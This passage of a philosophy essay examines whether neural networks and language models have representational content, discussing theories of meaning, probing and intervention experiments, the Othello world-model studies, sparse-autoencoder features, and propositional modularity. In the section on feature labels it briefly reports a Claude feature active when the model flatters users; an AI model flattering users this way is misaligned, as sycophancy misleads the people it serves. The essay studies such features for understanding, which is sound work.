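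The dog unit has a very small inferential role, since its firing mostly makes the network more likely to answer "dog". This counts slightly against the content *dog or lawn*, because "there is a dog or a lawn" doesn't imply "there is a dog". But the role doesn't distinguish *dog* from *barking animal* or *animal that people take for walks*. The network has no states for barking or walking, so on this theory the unit's content isn't very determinate. A language model, by contrast, connects "dog" with mammals, leads, vets and much else. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied this approach to language models in 2022.

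But the same set of connections might fit more than one set of things. A person could learn from a dictionary how thousands of unfamiliar words relate to one another without learning what any of them refers to. Adding connections rules out many interpretations, but it isn't obvious that connections could ever link the word "dog" to dogs without help from outside the dictionary. This is one reason some theories use inferential role to explain the content of abstract thought and information to explain the content of perception.

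### Structures inside and outside

A map represents a town partly because the distances between its marks correspond to the distances between places. Robert Cummins, Gerard O'Brien and Jonathan Opie, and Nicholas Shea have developed theories in which some mental states represent in a similar way. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the correspondence as a relation-preserving map, which pairs each internal state with an external thing so that relations between the states match relations between the things. The matching relations can be of different kinds, as when strong connections between brain cells correspond to short distances between places.

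A single unit that is either on or off has hardly any structure, so this theory gives the dog unit no determinate content on its own. The theory works better for a whole layer, where the distances between patterns might match how much the things themselves differ. For example, the patterns for two breeds of dog might be close together, with those for wolves a little further away and those for lawns much further.

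However, correspondence is too easy to find, because almost any structure corresponds to almost any other of the right size if their parts can be paired freely enough. Supporters of these theories therefore add that the system must exploit the correspondence. Williams, following Shea, divides this requirement into two conditions.

The first condition is that later processing must be sensitive to the internal relation. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and somebody could probably match their hues to something in the environment, but no process in the brain responds to them. The second condition is that the correspondence must help to explain the system's success. Distances between patterns in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies. Place cells in a rat's brain may meet both conditions. Each cell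 fires when the rat is in a particular spot, and cells for neighbouring spots are strongly connected. In some models of navigation, the rat uses these connections to find a short route to a goal. If these models are right, the rat's success depends on how well the connections match the layout of its surroundings.

The second condition also brings back part of the disjunction problem, because we have to define success before we can decide which correspondence explains it. Shea defines success using a history of selection or learning, much as teleosemantics does.

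Similarity between networks can't replace these conditions. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024, after finding that as models get larger and better, they increasingly represent the same inputs as similar, even when one model handles text and another images. They suggested that the models were converging on the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren object that even if two models organise their inputs in the same way, this doesn't settle what either model's states are about, or when they are wrong. If the neighbour trained a second network on the same photographs, it might well contain a unit that responds to lawns in the same way. The convergence may also be weaker than it looked. In 2026, Gröger and colleagues showed that larger models leave more room for chance correlations, and much of the apparent convergence disappeared when they corrected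 for this.

### Where further learning would lead

On Buckner's theory, a state's content depends on what the state is coming to indicate through learning. His three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past discriminations don't show that her idea was of cats alone. But she was likely to learn the difference, and Buckner says this is why her idea already meant *cat* and she was mistaken about the tiger.

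He defines a state's content as whatever property the state would be systematically likely to indicate better if error-correcting learning changed it in its actual environment. The learner has to detect the errors itself. Suppose it mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck. It expects quacking and feathers, and when these don't appear, it gives more weight to quacking the next time. It doesn't need to know in advance that learning will make its state better at indicating ducks, because it only compares what it expected with what it found. Changes that make its predictions worse tend not to last.

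On this theory, frogs that never stop snapping at pellets don't represent flies. Buckner allows that they may have simpler contents, but not the more demanding kind, which goes beyond what an animal can currently tell apart.

The dog unit doesn't have this demanding sort of content either, for two reasons. Training relied on the neighbour's labels to identify errors, and Buckner excludes such cases because the person who supplies the labels has already decided what is a dog. Also, the weights stopped changing when training ended, so the unit would always respond to the same lawns. This would change if the network predicted the next frame of a video and kept learning from its mistakes. Whenever it mistook a lawn for a dog, it would predict movement that didn't come. If the unit gradually stopped responding to lawns, Buckner could say that it had meant *dog* all along.

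Some experiments on animals work in a similar way. Ravens protect the food they hide more carefully when other ravens are watching. Sceptics said the ravens might be responding only to the direction of another bird's gaze. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) taught ravens to use a peephole to see where an experimenter hid food. They then let each raven hide its own food next to an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. The birds had no gaze to follow, but they hid their food as they did when another raven could see them. Buckner takes this as evidence that they had represented *seeing* from the start, because they could extend the idea to a new sign that another raven could see them.

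Buckner's theory makes present content depend on changes that may never happen. If the neighbour's garden contained only dogs, a learning network might never receive the evidence that would make it stop responding to lawns, and its content could differ from that of an identical network next door. Buckner accepts this dependence on the environment. He also ascribes a content only if the learner could come to recognise it more reliably when given good evidence of its mistakes.

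### Language models and the capital of Poland

The dog network at least receives images of dogs, but some language models receive only text, so it is less clear how their states could be about anything other than text. Williams asks whether structural correspondence could help.

Some correspondences are easy to find. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared language models' activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional map of colours, and found a modest match. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. But people also use the words for similar colours in similar ways. The models may be using a match between their activations and patterns in the text, and the match with the colours may be a side effect.

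Williams therefore looks for signs that models exploit correspondences. He cites Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), who studied how a language model answers questions about capital cities. In some layers, the model added a vector that changed its provisional answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector in other contexts, it often made the model more likely to answer "Beijing" for China or "Mogadishu" for Somalia, although it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. This suggests that the relation between two patterns can affect what a model does. Whether the relation stands for a fact about cities or a habit of writers depends on what counts as success for the model.

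Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people have heard. A language model still answers "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict the next word in ordinary text, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

Williams uses the model's training to choose between these tasks. In the first stage, pre-training, the loss depends only on which word comes next, so the model isn't penalised for predicting a false sentence if it is the likely one. In one common later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. If they prefer true answers, the truth of those answers is one cause of the model's later behaviour. Williams concludes that such a model can have the task of giving true answers, while a model with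 only pre-training has the task of predicting text.

A model that only predicts text might still represent the world in order to predict that text. If a character in a story is bad at geography, the model could start from a country's real capital and then work out a plausible mistake. To test for this, Williams suggests changing a model's activations so that they match the real capitals more closely in one trial and the usual word pairings more closely in another. These sometimes differ, as "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Researchers could then see which change improved the model's performance more, by the standard of success that fits its training.

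Nobody has run exactly this test in the work Williams discusses. Chen and colleagues (2023) came close when they pushed models' activations away from the correct coordinates of cities and found that the models got worse at naming the cities' countries. But they didn't compare this with the effect of disrupting word patterns. They also judged the answers by whether they were true, although the models had only been pre-trained. Williams concludes that structural correspondence could give a language model content about the world, but that the evidence doesn't yet show when it does.

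Teleosemantic arguments about language models have reached different conclusions. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models, particularly those trained with human feedback, have the kind of causal history that gives their states meaning. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) argues instead that pre-training makes a model's states represent how words occur together, and that later training directs them towards human beliefs rather than the world.

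In the Kraków case, people who hadn't heard the news would reward "Warsaw" and so train the model to match their beliefs. But teachers also reward pupils for saying what the teachers believe, and the pupils still end up with beliefs about Poland. In both cases, the answer usually earns approval because it is true. The comparison is weaker when the people giving feedback prefer answers that merely sound right. Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that has to run, where the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

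### Borrowed meaning

John Searle thought that a computer could satisfy any such theory and still have no meaning of its own. In his 1980 Chinese Room argument, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose symbols to send back. His answers are good, but he doesn't understand them or the questions. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols isn't enough for understanding, and that a computer's symbols have meaning only for the people who write and read them.

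The lamp on Nora's panel has this kind of borrowed, or derived, meaning. Piccinini points out that not all content can be derived. If every state got its content from another state that already had content, the chain would never end, so something must have original content.

The usual reply to Searle's example is that the man is only one part of the system, and the question is whether the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and still not understand Chinese. But even if he is right about understanding, his example leaves open whether any state in the system is about something, because the theories above base content on causes, history and use, which a description of the rules leaves out.

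People also choose the purpose of a network's training, as the neighbour did by training the network on dogs, but this need not make all its content derived. Breeders chose sheepdogs for their skill with sheep, yet a sheepdog's perception of a sheep isn't about sheep only because the breeder says so. English speakers give the word "dog" on the network's output its meaning. No such convention applies to the unit in the middle, so if it means *dog*, that is because of what happened in training.

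Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, instead deny that a language model's output has meaning. They think that words need intentions behind them to have meaning on any occasion, and that language models don't have intentions of the right kind. For example, a speaker who says "A bat is stuck in the window" may mean the animal or the sports equipment. They argue that the speaker's intention settles which one is meant, even if everyone else understands the other.

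One reply is that speakers often defer to others. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that Sita might overhear the remark without knowing which kind of bat it was about, and then report that someone said a bat was stuck in the window. Her report takes its meaning from the original speaker. They think such deference is rare with ambiguous words and don't accept that it can replace intentions in general. Even if they are right about a model's sentences, the states that produce those sentences could still be about things. Anyone trying to show that a model lacks intentions would also have to address the content of those states.

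### Contact with the world

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagined a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable that two English speakers use to send messages between their islands. The octopus learns which signals usually follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers in the other's place. It has never come across a coconut, and Bender and Koller don't think it can connect the word "coconut" with coconuts, however well it answers. They think a model trained only on text is in the same position.

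Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model does have a causal connection with coconuts, through the people who saw them and wrote about them. They also point out that a representation doesn't have to be an effect of what it represents. A barometer can represent a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading; a fall in air pressure causes both.

A long causal chain can't be enough to give a state its content, since the text also has causal connections with keyboards and printers. The chain needs to carry information about coconuts, and Williams doubts that words always do this. People talk about coconuts when none are nearby, and they also write fiction, make plans and tell lies, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is present. But a large body of text can carry information that a single word doesn't. People often write about opening coconuts with tools, for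 example, which is some evidence that coconuts have hard shells.

In a similar reply, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produced the messages, as scientists do about things they can't see. They cite an experiment by Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained transformers on sequences from a process with hidden states. The trained transformers' activations reflected how probable each hidden state was, although the training data contained only the process's outputs. This shows that a network can learn about a hidden cause from its effects. But the process was artificial and had a known structure, so the experiment doesn't show how much a language model has learned about the real world from text.

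Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish several kinds of "grounding", including connection to the senses and body, connection to other speakers, and the connection between a representation and what it refers to. They think the last kind is what matters for whether states are about the world. If so, a network without smell or touch could still represent coconuts. Similarly, someone blind from birth can have beliefs about the Moon, though that person has plenty of other contact with the world. The objection about text also doesn't apply to the many current models that take in images.

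### Identical networks with different pasts

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth (1975) is an imaginary planet just like ours, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different substance that looks and tastes like H₂O. Before anybody knew chemistry, a person on Earth who said "water" was talking about H₂O, and a duplicate on Twin Earth was talking about the other liquid, though nothing inside their heads made the difference. Their bodies contain different liquids, but this isn't supposed to matter. Externalism is the view that what a word or thought is about can depend on facts outside the head.

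Suppose that Twin Earth has animals that look like dogs but share no ancestors with them, and that Nora's neighbour has a counterpart there who takes identical photographs. The two networks end up with exactly the same weights. On causal and teleosemantic theories, the unit on Earth may mean *dog* while its twin means something else. On a purely internal inferential-role theory, only the connections inside the networks matter, so the units mean the same. Twin Earth is therefore an objection to the idea that engineers could read all of a network's contents from its weights. The same objection applies to people, so it isn't a reason to think that networks have no content.

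Some philosophers think the twins also share a kind of content, such as *the doglike animal found around here*, which would help to explain why they behave identically. The difference in content can't change what the units do, because the same numbers pass through both networks. But under Dretske's distinction, it can help to explain why each unit came to be connected to its output, since dogs are part of the reason on Earth and other animals are part of the reason on Twin Earth.

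In Donald Davidson's Swampman example (1987), lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a person. The duplicate walks and talks like the person but has no evolutionary or personal history, so on the usual versions of teleosemantics, its states aren't about anything. Many people find this hard to believe. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that the Swampman has no settled content at first, but says it can acquire content once it starts interacting with its surroundings and learning from the results.

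An ordinary copy of a trained network is not a Swampman, because its weights result from the original's training. A closer example would be a network whose randomly generated weights happened to match the dog network's. It would sort photographs just as well as the dog network. But if its weights never changed, it would never learn anything, and Shea's reply would seem not to apply.

Shea thinks that learning is only one of the processes that can stabilise behaviour. Williams explains that Shea also includes cases where what a system does helps it to persist. If the neighbour kept the random network because it was good at finding dogs, and deleted others that weren't, its success would start to explain why it was still there. The unit might then come to mean *dog* without any change inside it. Philosophers who think content depends only on present organisation and use would say that the unit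 meant the same as the original one from the moment it appeared.

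## Do networks use the content that probes find?

William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that a state isn't a representation just because it responds reliably to something and has effects. His example was the firing pin of a gun, which moves when someone pulls the trigger and causes the shot. The pin's movement carries information about the trigger, but there is no need to say that it represents anything. Ramsey used the term "job description challenge" for the demand that anyone who calls a state a representation should be able to explain how it works as one in the system.

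Every activation in a neural network is a little like a gun's firing pin, because the input causes it and it helps cause the output. In 2017 Ramsey complained that people were calling everything in this intermediate role a representation, which he thought was an "utterly vacuous outlook". We can use theories of content to work out what the dog unit in the neighbour's network would represent if it represents anything. Whether it does depends partly on how the rest of the network uses it. Researchers can investigate this by reading and changing a network's activations.

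### Reading, removing and correcting

Suppose that developers train BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One possible explanation is that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb, but that can be true only if something in the network represents parts of speech and got this one wrong. Harding uses this example in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* to introduce three conditions. A network's activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the network uses that information to do its task, and the activations could misrepresent the property.

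Harding tests for information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations. To test for part of speech, a researcher trains the probe on the activations for many words, each labeled with its part of speech, and then tests it on words it hasn't seen. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that informational theories of content explain why a probe's success should matter.

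The amount of information is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z before anyone looks at the activations h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the words are nouns and half are verbs, H(Z) is 1 bit. If the probe's average loss on new words is 0.2 bits, at most 0.2 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activations carry at least 0.8 bits. They may carry more, because a better probe might have a lower loss.

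However, a powerful probe can mislead. If the activations only recorded which word the network was given, a large enough probe could memorize the part of speech of every common word. The probe would then succeed even if the network had not computed parts of speech. Researchers therefore prefer small probes, often linear ones, which multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results.

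Researchers test for use with an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations. Suppose a model has to continue "The man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. A researcher changes the activations so that probes can no longer tell whether the subject is singular or plural. If the model was using that information, the probabilities should move towards 50 per cent each. A switch from "is" to "was" would not show that the model had been using the number of the subject, because "was" is also singular.

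To test for misrepresentation, the researcher does the reverse, taking a sentence that the model got wrong and changing the activations so that probes read the property correctly. In the first example, this means changing the reading of "waltzes" from verb to noun. If the proposed explanation is right, BERT should become more likely to accept the sentence.

Both interventions have to affect only the property being tested, which is hard because the same activations carry information about many others. An attempt to remove the subject's grammatical number might also disrupt the model's analysis of which words belong together, and that disruption could be what changes the answer. Harding proposes training probes for the other properties and checking that their readings stay roughly the same. Nobody can do this for every property, and some properties the network uses may not correspond to any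 human concept. Researchers can also compare the intervention with random changes of the same size. Harding allows that if two properties can't be separated at all, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts conditions much like the first two but rejects the third. A driver who uses only the highways will do well with a map of Toronto that gets every other road wrong, while a driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will keep getting lost. Yetman concludes that a representation's accuracy or inaccuracy doesn't by itself explain success or failure, so the possibility of misrepresentation needn't be a condition. I think the example supports a weaker conclusion. The map's other roads are wrong even if nobody drives on them, so the map can still misrepresent the city. But the example does show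 that correcting a representation won't always improve the result, so Harding's test can miss some errors.

### A network that learned Othello

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Because a disc can change colour several times, a list of moves doesn't directly show each disc's current colour.

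Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer only to predict the next move in games of Othello. The training data were lists of moves from 20 million games, which a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random. Othello starts with four discs on the board, which leaves 60 squares to play on, so the model's vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square. The researchers gave the model no rules and no board, and nothing in the input showed which squares were adjacent.

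After training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. It could not have memorised every game, but the researchers also tested for memorisation directly. They chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy of the model without any games that began with it. On games it had never seen, this copy made illegal predictions 0.02 per cent of the time.

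Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would have been wrong 47 per cent of the time. The linear probes' lowest error rate was 20.4 per cent, not much better than the 26.7 per cent on an untrained network. Probes with an extra, non-linear layer had an error rate of only 1.7 per cent at the best layer of the trained network, but the extra layer hardly helped on the untrained one. This suggests that the probes weren't simply computing the board from a record of the moves.

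The researchers then tested whether the network used this information. They chose a square in a game in progress and gradually adjusted the activations until the probe gave a different colour for that square. Changing a single layer wasn't enough, because later layers also used activations from earlier in the game, which still reflected the original colour. So they repeated the change in every layer from the middle of the network onwards.

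If the network was using the board, its predictions should have matched the altered board. For example, suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the white disc is changed to black, the move becomes illegal unless it traps a disc in another direction.

If an altered board had ten legal moves, the researchers took the network's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 cases, while its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on the same boards. In another 1,000 cases, the researchers used boards that no legal game could produce. The network averaged 0.06 errors on these, compared with 2.59 for its original predictions.

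The network's predictions were still right for the impossible boards, which no legal sequence of moves leads to. This is important because the moves in a game determine the position on the board, so the activations could simply have labelled the sequence of moves so far, and the probe could have translated this label into a board. But no legal sequence corresponds to an impossible board, so the network can't have learned what usually follows one.

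These results also partly meet Ramsey's challenge. A firing pin has the same effect every time, but the effect of the network's state for a square depends on the states for the squares around it. The state affects which moves the network predicts to be legal, just as the colour of a disc, together with the discs around it, affects which moves are legal in the game. This is a reason to say the state stands in for the disc.

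The interventions also show what an error would look like. After a change, the activations no longer matched the actual game, and the network predicted moves that fit the board decoded by the probe instead. Harding's test would start with mistakes the network makes without intervention. Li and colleagues trained another model on games from human championships, and 5.17 per cent of its top predictions were illegal. If the probe showed a wrong disc in one of these cases, a researcher could change the activations to correct it and see whether the prediction became legal.

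### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was non-linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network and found that linear probes were much more accurate when they classified each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Their accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent, slightly better than the best non-linear probe for black and white.

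Suppose, as a simplified case, that one activation is +1 when the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move, and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. On Black's turns +1 means a black disc, and on White's turns it means a white one. A linear probe for disc colour gives this activation a fixed weight, so it can't reverse the interpretation when the turn changes. A non-linear probe can, if the activations also encode whose turn it is.

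Nanda and colleagues could also change the board by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. When they changed a disc from one player's to the other's, the network made 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. When they erased a disc by adding the vector for "empty", it made 0.02 errors on average.

The researchers used the categories black and white, which are obvious to someone looking at a board but inconvenient for predicting legal moves. A network using them would need one rule for Black's turns and another for White's. If it instead represents discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, it needs only the rule that a move must trap the opponent's discs. This probably helps explain why training led the network to represent discs this way.

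The researchers also chose the word "mine", and it can mislead. The network predicts both players' moves, so a disc that is "mine" on one move is "yours" on the next, unless it changes colour in between. The label doesn't show that the network has any idea of itself as a player. A more cautious label would be *belongs to the player about to move*.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between "black" and "white" and "mine" and "yours", so the amount of information can't show which labels are right. A single intervention can't show this either, because on Black's turn, changing a disc from white to black is the same as changing it from "yours" to "mine". The best evidence for "mine" and "yours" is that the same vector has the same effect on both players' turns. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the network's attention mechanism that used only one player's moves. A probe may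 therefore fail because the researcher tested for the wrong property, and even if it succeeds, a different property might better describe the network's processing.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, also tested other models on the Othello task. They used seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report recovering the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy by an unsupervised method (one that uses no labelled examples). The models had learned very similar features of the board, so the original result is less likely to be peculiar to one network. But similar features are evidence that the models contain information about the board, and it still takes interventions to show that each model uses it.

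### Memorised answers and rules of thumb

Some critics think that language models work mainly by memorising which words go together. In the extreme version of this view, a model is a look-up table, which stores each input with its output and retrieves that output when the input comes up again. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't include 13 × 12, but someone who knows how to multiply can work it out.

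Yetman argues that language models don't always work like this. One piece of evidence is the Othello model that coped with an opening it had never seen. Another is an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), who gave a language model 60 examples of colour codes with their names and asked it to name new colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34 per cent of the time. The model had probably come across many of these codes in its training text, so the researchers also rotated the whole colour space. Each code now went with a different name, but similar colours still had similar codes. The model scored 36 per cent on this version, but only 13 per cent when the researchers assigned the names at random. It seems to have used the relations between colours, although its answers were wrong most of the time.

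A defender of the memory view could reply that a model looks up the nearest match rather than an exact one. For example, a translation program might store the French for "cat" and "kitten" along with each word's letter pairs. Given "kitty", which it has never seen, the program answers "chaton" because "kitty" shares more pairs with "kitten" than with "cat". Yetman replies that this isn't a real alternative, because the program uses stored representations of its input. That may be right, but the representations in this example are of spelling, and a program can represent spelling without representing kittens. Yetman leaves open what language models represent, so the argument doesn't show that they represent anything beyond text.

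Good answers to new questions don't prove that a system represents what the questions are about. In Yetman's example, Maha usually drives home by the same route, and one day her partner asks her to collect the children from school. If she arrives home with them, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road, or taken every right turn and been lucky with the street layout.

Language models can succeed by similar means. McCoy and colleagues (2019) found that when BERT decided whether one sentence follows from another, it often relied on whether the second sentence used only words from the first. This rule works well on many ordinary test questions, but it also implies that "the cat chased the dog" follows from "the dog chased the cat". When the researchers tested BERT on questions for which the rule fails, it did badly.

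In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues showed that a network can predict well without a coherent model of its domain. They trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always gave turns that a driver could make, but the map the researchers reconstructed from these directions contained streets that don't exist. The models also did much worse when a detour was necessary. The researchers found that an Othello model trained on random games had learned a coherent version of the game, while one trained on championship games had not. Random games include many positions that good players would avoid, which may force a network to learn the rules more fully.

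Even the original Othello network doesn't seem to rely on its representation of the board in the same way throughout a game. Nanda and colleagues checked which layer first gave the right legal moves and which first gave the right board. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. By then most squares are full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may be able to use a shortcut. But when the researchers altered the network's representation of the board late in the game, its predictions still changed to fit, with an average of only 0.112 errors. The network may combine a representation of the board with rules of thumb, as Maha might use a map only when she leaves her usual route.

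### Features and their labels

Researchers knew what to look for in the Othello network, but they rarely do in a large language model. Examining single units often helps little, because many of them respond to several unrelated things.

One explanation for this is superposition, a form of distributed representation in which each feature has its own direction in activation space and the directions interfere only slightly. For example, two units can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart, as long as two features are rarely active together. Thousands of units can hold a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

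A sparse autoencoder is used to separate these features. It is a second network that learns to reproduce the first network's activations using a very large middle layer in which only a few units can be active at once. Each unit corresponds to a direction in the first network's activations, and researchers hope that it also corresponds to something they can understand.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Chalmers explains that their largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with only about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed to have an interpretation, although Claude supplied the interpretations. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When the researchers raised the corresponding feature to ten times its original activation, the model talked about the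 bridge constantly and claimed to be the bridge.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use "feature" for a direction in the network (the vehicle) and sometimes for what that direction represents (the content), such as the Golden Gate Bridge. "We found a Golden Gate Bridge feature" can therefore sound like a discovery about content when the researchers have found a direction and labelled it.

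A feature's label can be based on information (what activates the feature) or on use (what the feature causes). For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the two methods give roughly the same label. But Chalmers notes that other bridges can also activate the feature, so *Golden Gate Bridge* may be too narrow a label for its inputs, even if it fits its outputs.

The two methods can also give different results. For example, a feature might be active whenever a text mentions Rwanda, but changing it might have no effect on what the model writes about Rwanda. The inputs would then support the label "Rwanda" and the outputs wouldn't. The network may not use the information the feature carries, or it may have a second feature that has the same effect. A researcher would have to change both features to find out.

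Chalmers uses another of the Claude features to show that a label can be accurate without giving the feature's content. The researchers called it "sycophancy" because it is active when the model flatters people. But he points out that someone can be a sycophant without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept. The feature might encode the goal of flattering the user. Or it might make the model flatter people without being about flattery, just as a glass of wine can make Nora talkative without being about talkativeness.

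Further experiments could help tell these possibilities apart. If the feature represents sycophancy, it should be active when the model reads about a courtier flattering a king, even if the model's own answer is blunt. Changing the feature should also affect whether the model describes the courtier as a flatterer. If changing it affects only how much the model praises the user, the feature is more like a disposition.

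Greatly increasing a feature's activation shows what the feature can cause, which may not be what it usually does. Setting a feature to ten times its normal level, for example, may push the network into a state that no ordinary text would produce. Smaller changes, and experiments that turn the feature off when it would normally be active, are better evidence of its ordinary role.

It is also unclear how many features there are to label. In a larger autoencoder, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, so "bridges" might become "suspension bridges" and "stone bridges". Williams and colleagues doubt that there has to be one correct way to divide up a network. Biologists study both organs and cells, and neither level is the only real one. This seems right for explaining how a network works, but it is more awkward for content, because applying "suspension bridge" to a stone bridge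 would be a mistake, while applying "bridge" would not.

### What a successful intervention leaves open

Suppose the engineer examines the office heating network again after more training, and this time a probe finds a pattern that is present whenever the door is open. She shuts the door and adds the pattern to the activations, and the radiators in the hall go off. She now knows that the pattern carries information about the door and that the network uses the pattern to control the radiators.

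She doesn't yet know whether the pattern means *the door is open* or *there is a draught*, or is just an instruction to turn the radiators off. To separate the door from the draught, she could open a window while the door is shut and see whether the pattern appears. To test whether it is just an instruction, she needs a situation where an open door calls for something else. If the door is open in a hard frost, the network might normally ring the caretaker's phone and leave the radiators on to protect the pipes. If adding the pattern during a frost makes the phone ring and leaves the radiators on, the pattern isn't simply an instruction to turn them off. But if adding it turns the radiators off in every situation, there may be no good reason to prefer "the door is open" to "turn off the radiators".

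The Othello network has already passed a test like this, because the effect of each disc depended on the rest of the board. This is strong evidence that the network uses a structure that matches the board, but it doesn't show what would make that structure correct or incorrect. Harding's tests measure success at a task the researcher specifies. She says she does this to avoid the question of whether a network's states have meaning independently of human interpretation, so that question would remain open even if a network passed all her tests.

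As with the twin dog networks, what the Othello network's states are about may depend on where its training data came from. Probes and interventions can't show where that was. A program generated the lists of moves that Li and colleagues used, so no physical discs were involved, and their network's states may be about nothing more specific than positions in a game with those rules.

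## Can single beliefs be found inside a network?

The Othello probes read the state of one square at one point in a game, and a few moves later the reading may be out of date. Beliefs usually last longer. Nora has believed for years that Paris is the capital of France. If a language model has the same belief, Chalmers would place it in the weights, which stay the same from one question to the next. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that nobody could find such a belief in a certain kind of network, because no part of the network holds only that belief. They added that if human memory works the same way, people don't have beliefs either.

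### Henry, Alice and Inspector Clouseau

"Folk psychology" is the philosophers' name for the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. Ramsey and colleagues treat it as a theory, which could turn out to be false. They think it is committed to a cluster of claims that they call propositional modularity:

- Beliefs and desires are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one of them while the rest stay as they were.
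- They are semantically interpretable. Each has a content, and its typical causes and effects depend on that content. For example, people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby.
- They are causally active, which means that they produce other beliefs and desires and, eventually, behaviour.

Suppose Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but has forgotten nothing else. We can easily understand this, which suggests that we think of beliefs as things a person can lose one at a time. Henry couldn't have had the belief without knowing something about cars, keys and refrigerators, but once he knows about them, he can gain or lose this one belief by itself.

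Alice wants to send some e-mails, which she can do from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant, who will be there. She goes to the office. Folk psychology assumes there is a fact about whether she went because of one desire, the other, or both. She may have gone only to talk to her assistant, even though her desire to send e-mails would have been enough to make her go if the assistant had been away.

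Inspector Clouseau's case is similar but involves beliefs. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the morning train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and we assume that there is usually a definite answer.

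Many older models of memory fit this picture well. In a semantic network, for example, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A psychologist can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else, or check whether a particular search reached it.

### Sixteen propositions in 73 numbers

Ramsey and colleagues built a small neural network, Network A, to show what memory without such nodes would be like. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to judge 16 propositions about dogs, cats and fish, ten true and six false. Each proposition was encoded as 16 ones and zeros. "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111, where the first half stands for dogs and the second for fur. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

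The network has 64 connections from the input units to the hidden units and four from the hidden units to the output. Each connection has a weight, and each hidden unit and the output unit has a bias, a number the network adds to the unit's total, so training had to set 73 numbers. The code for fur is the same in "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have fur", so the weights on those input units help with both answers. All four hidden units are involved in every answer. Each of the 73 numbers helps to store many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a single proposition played a causal role in a particular answer.

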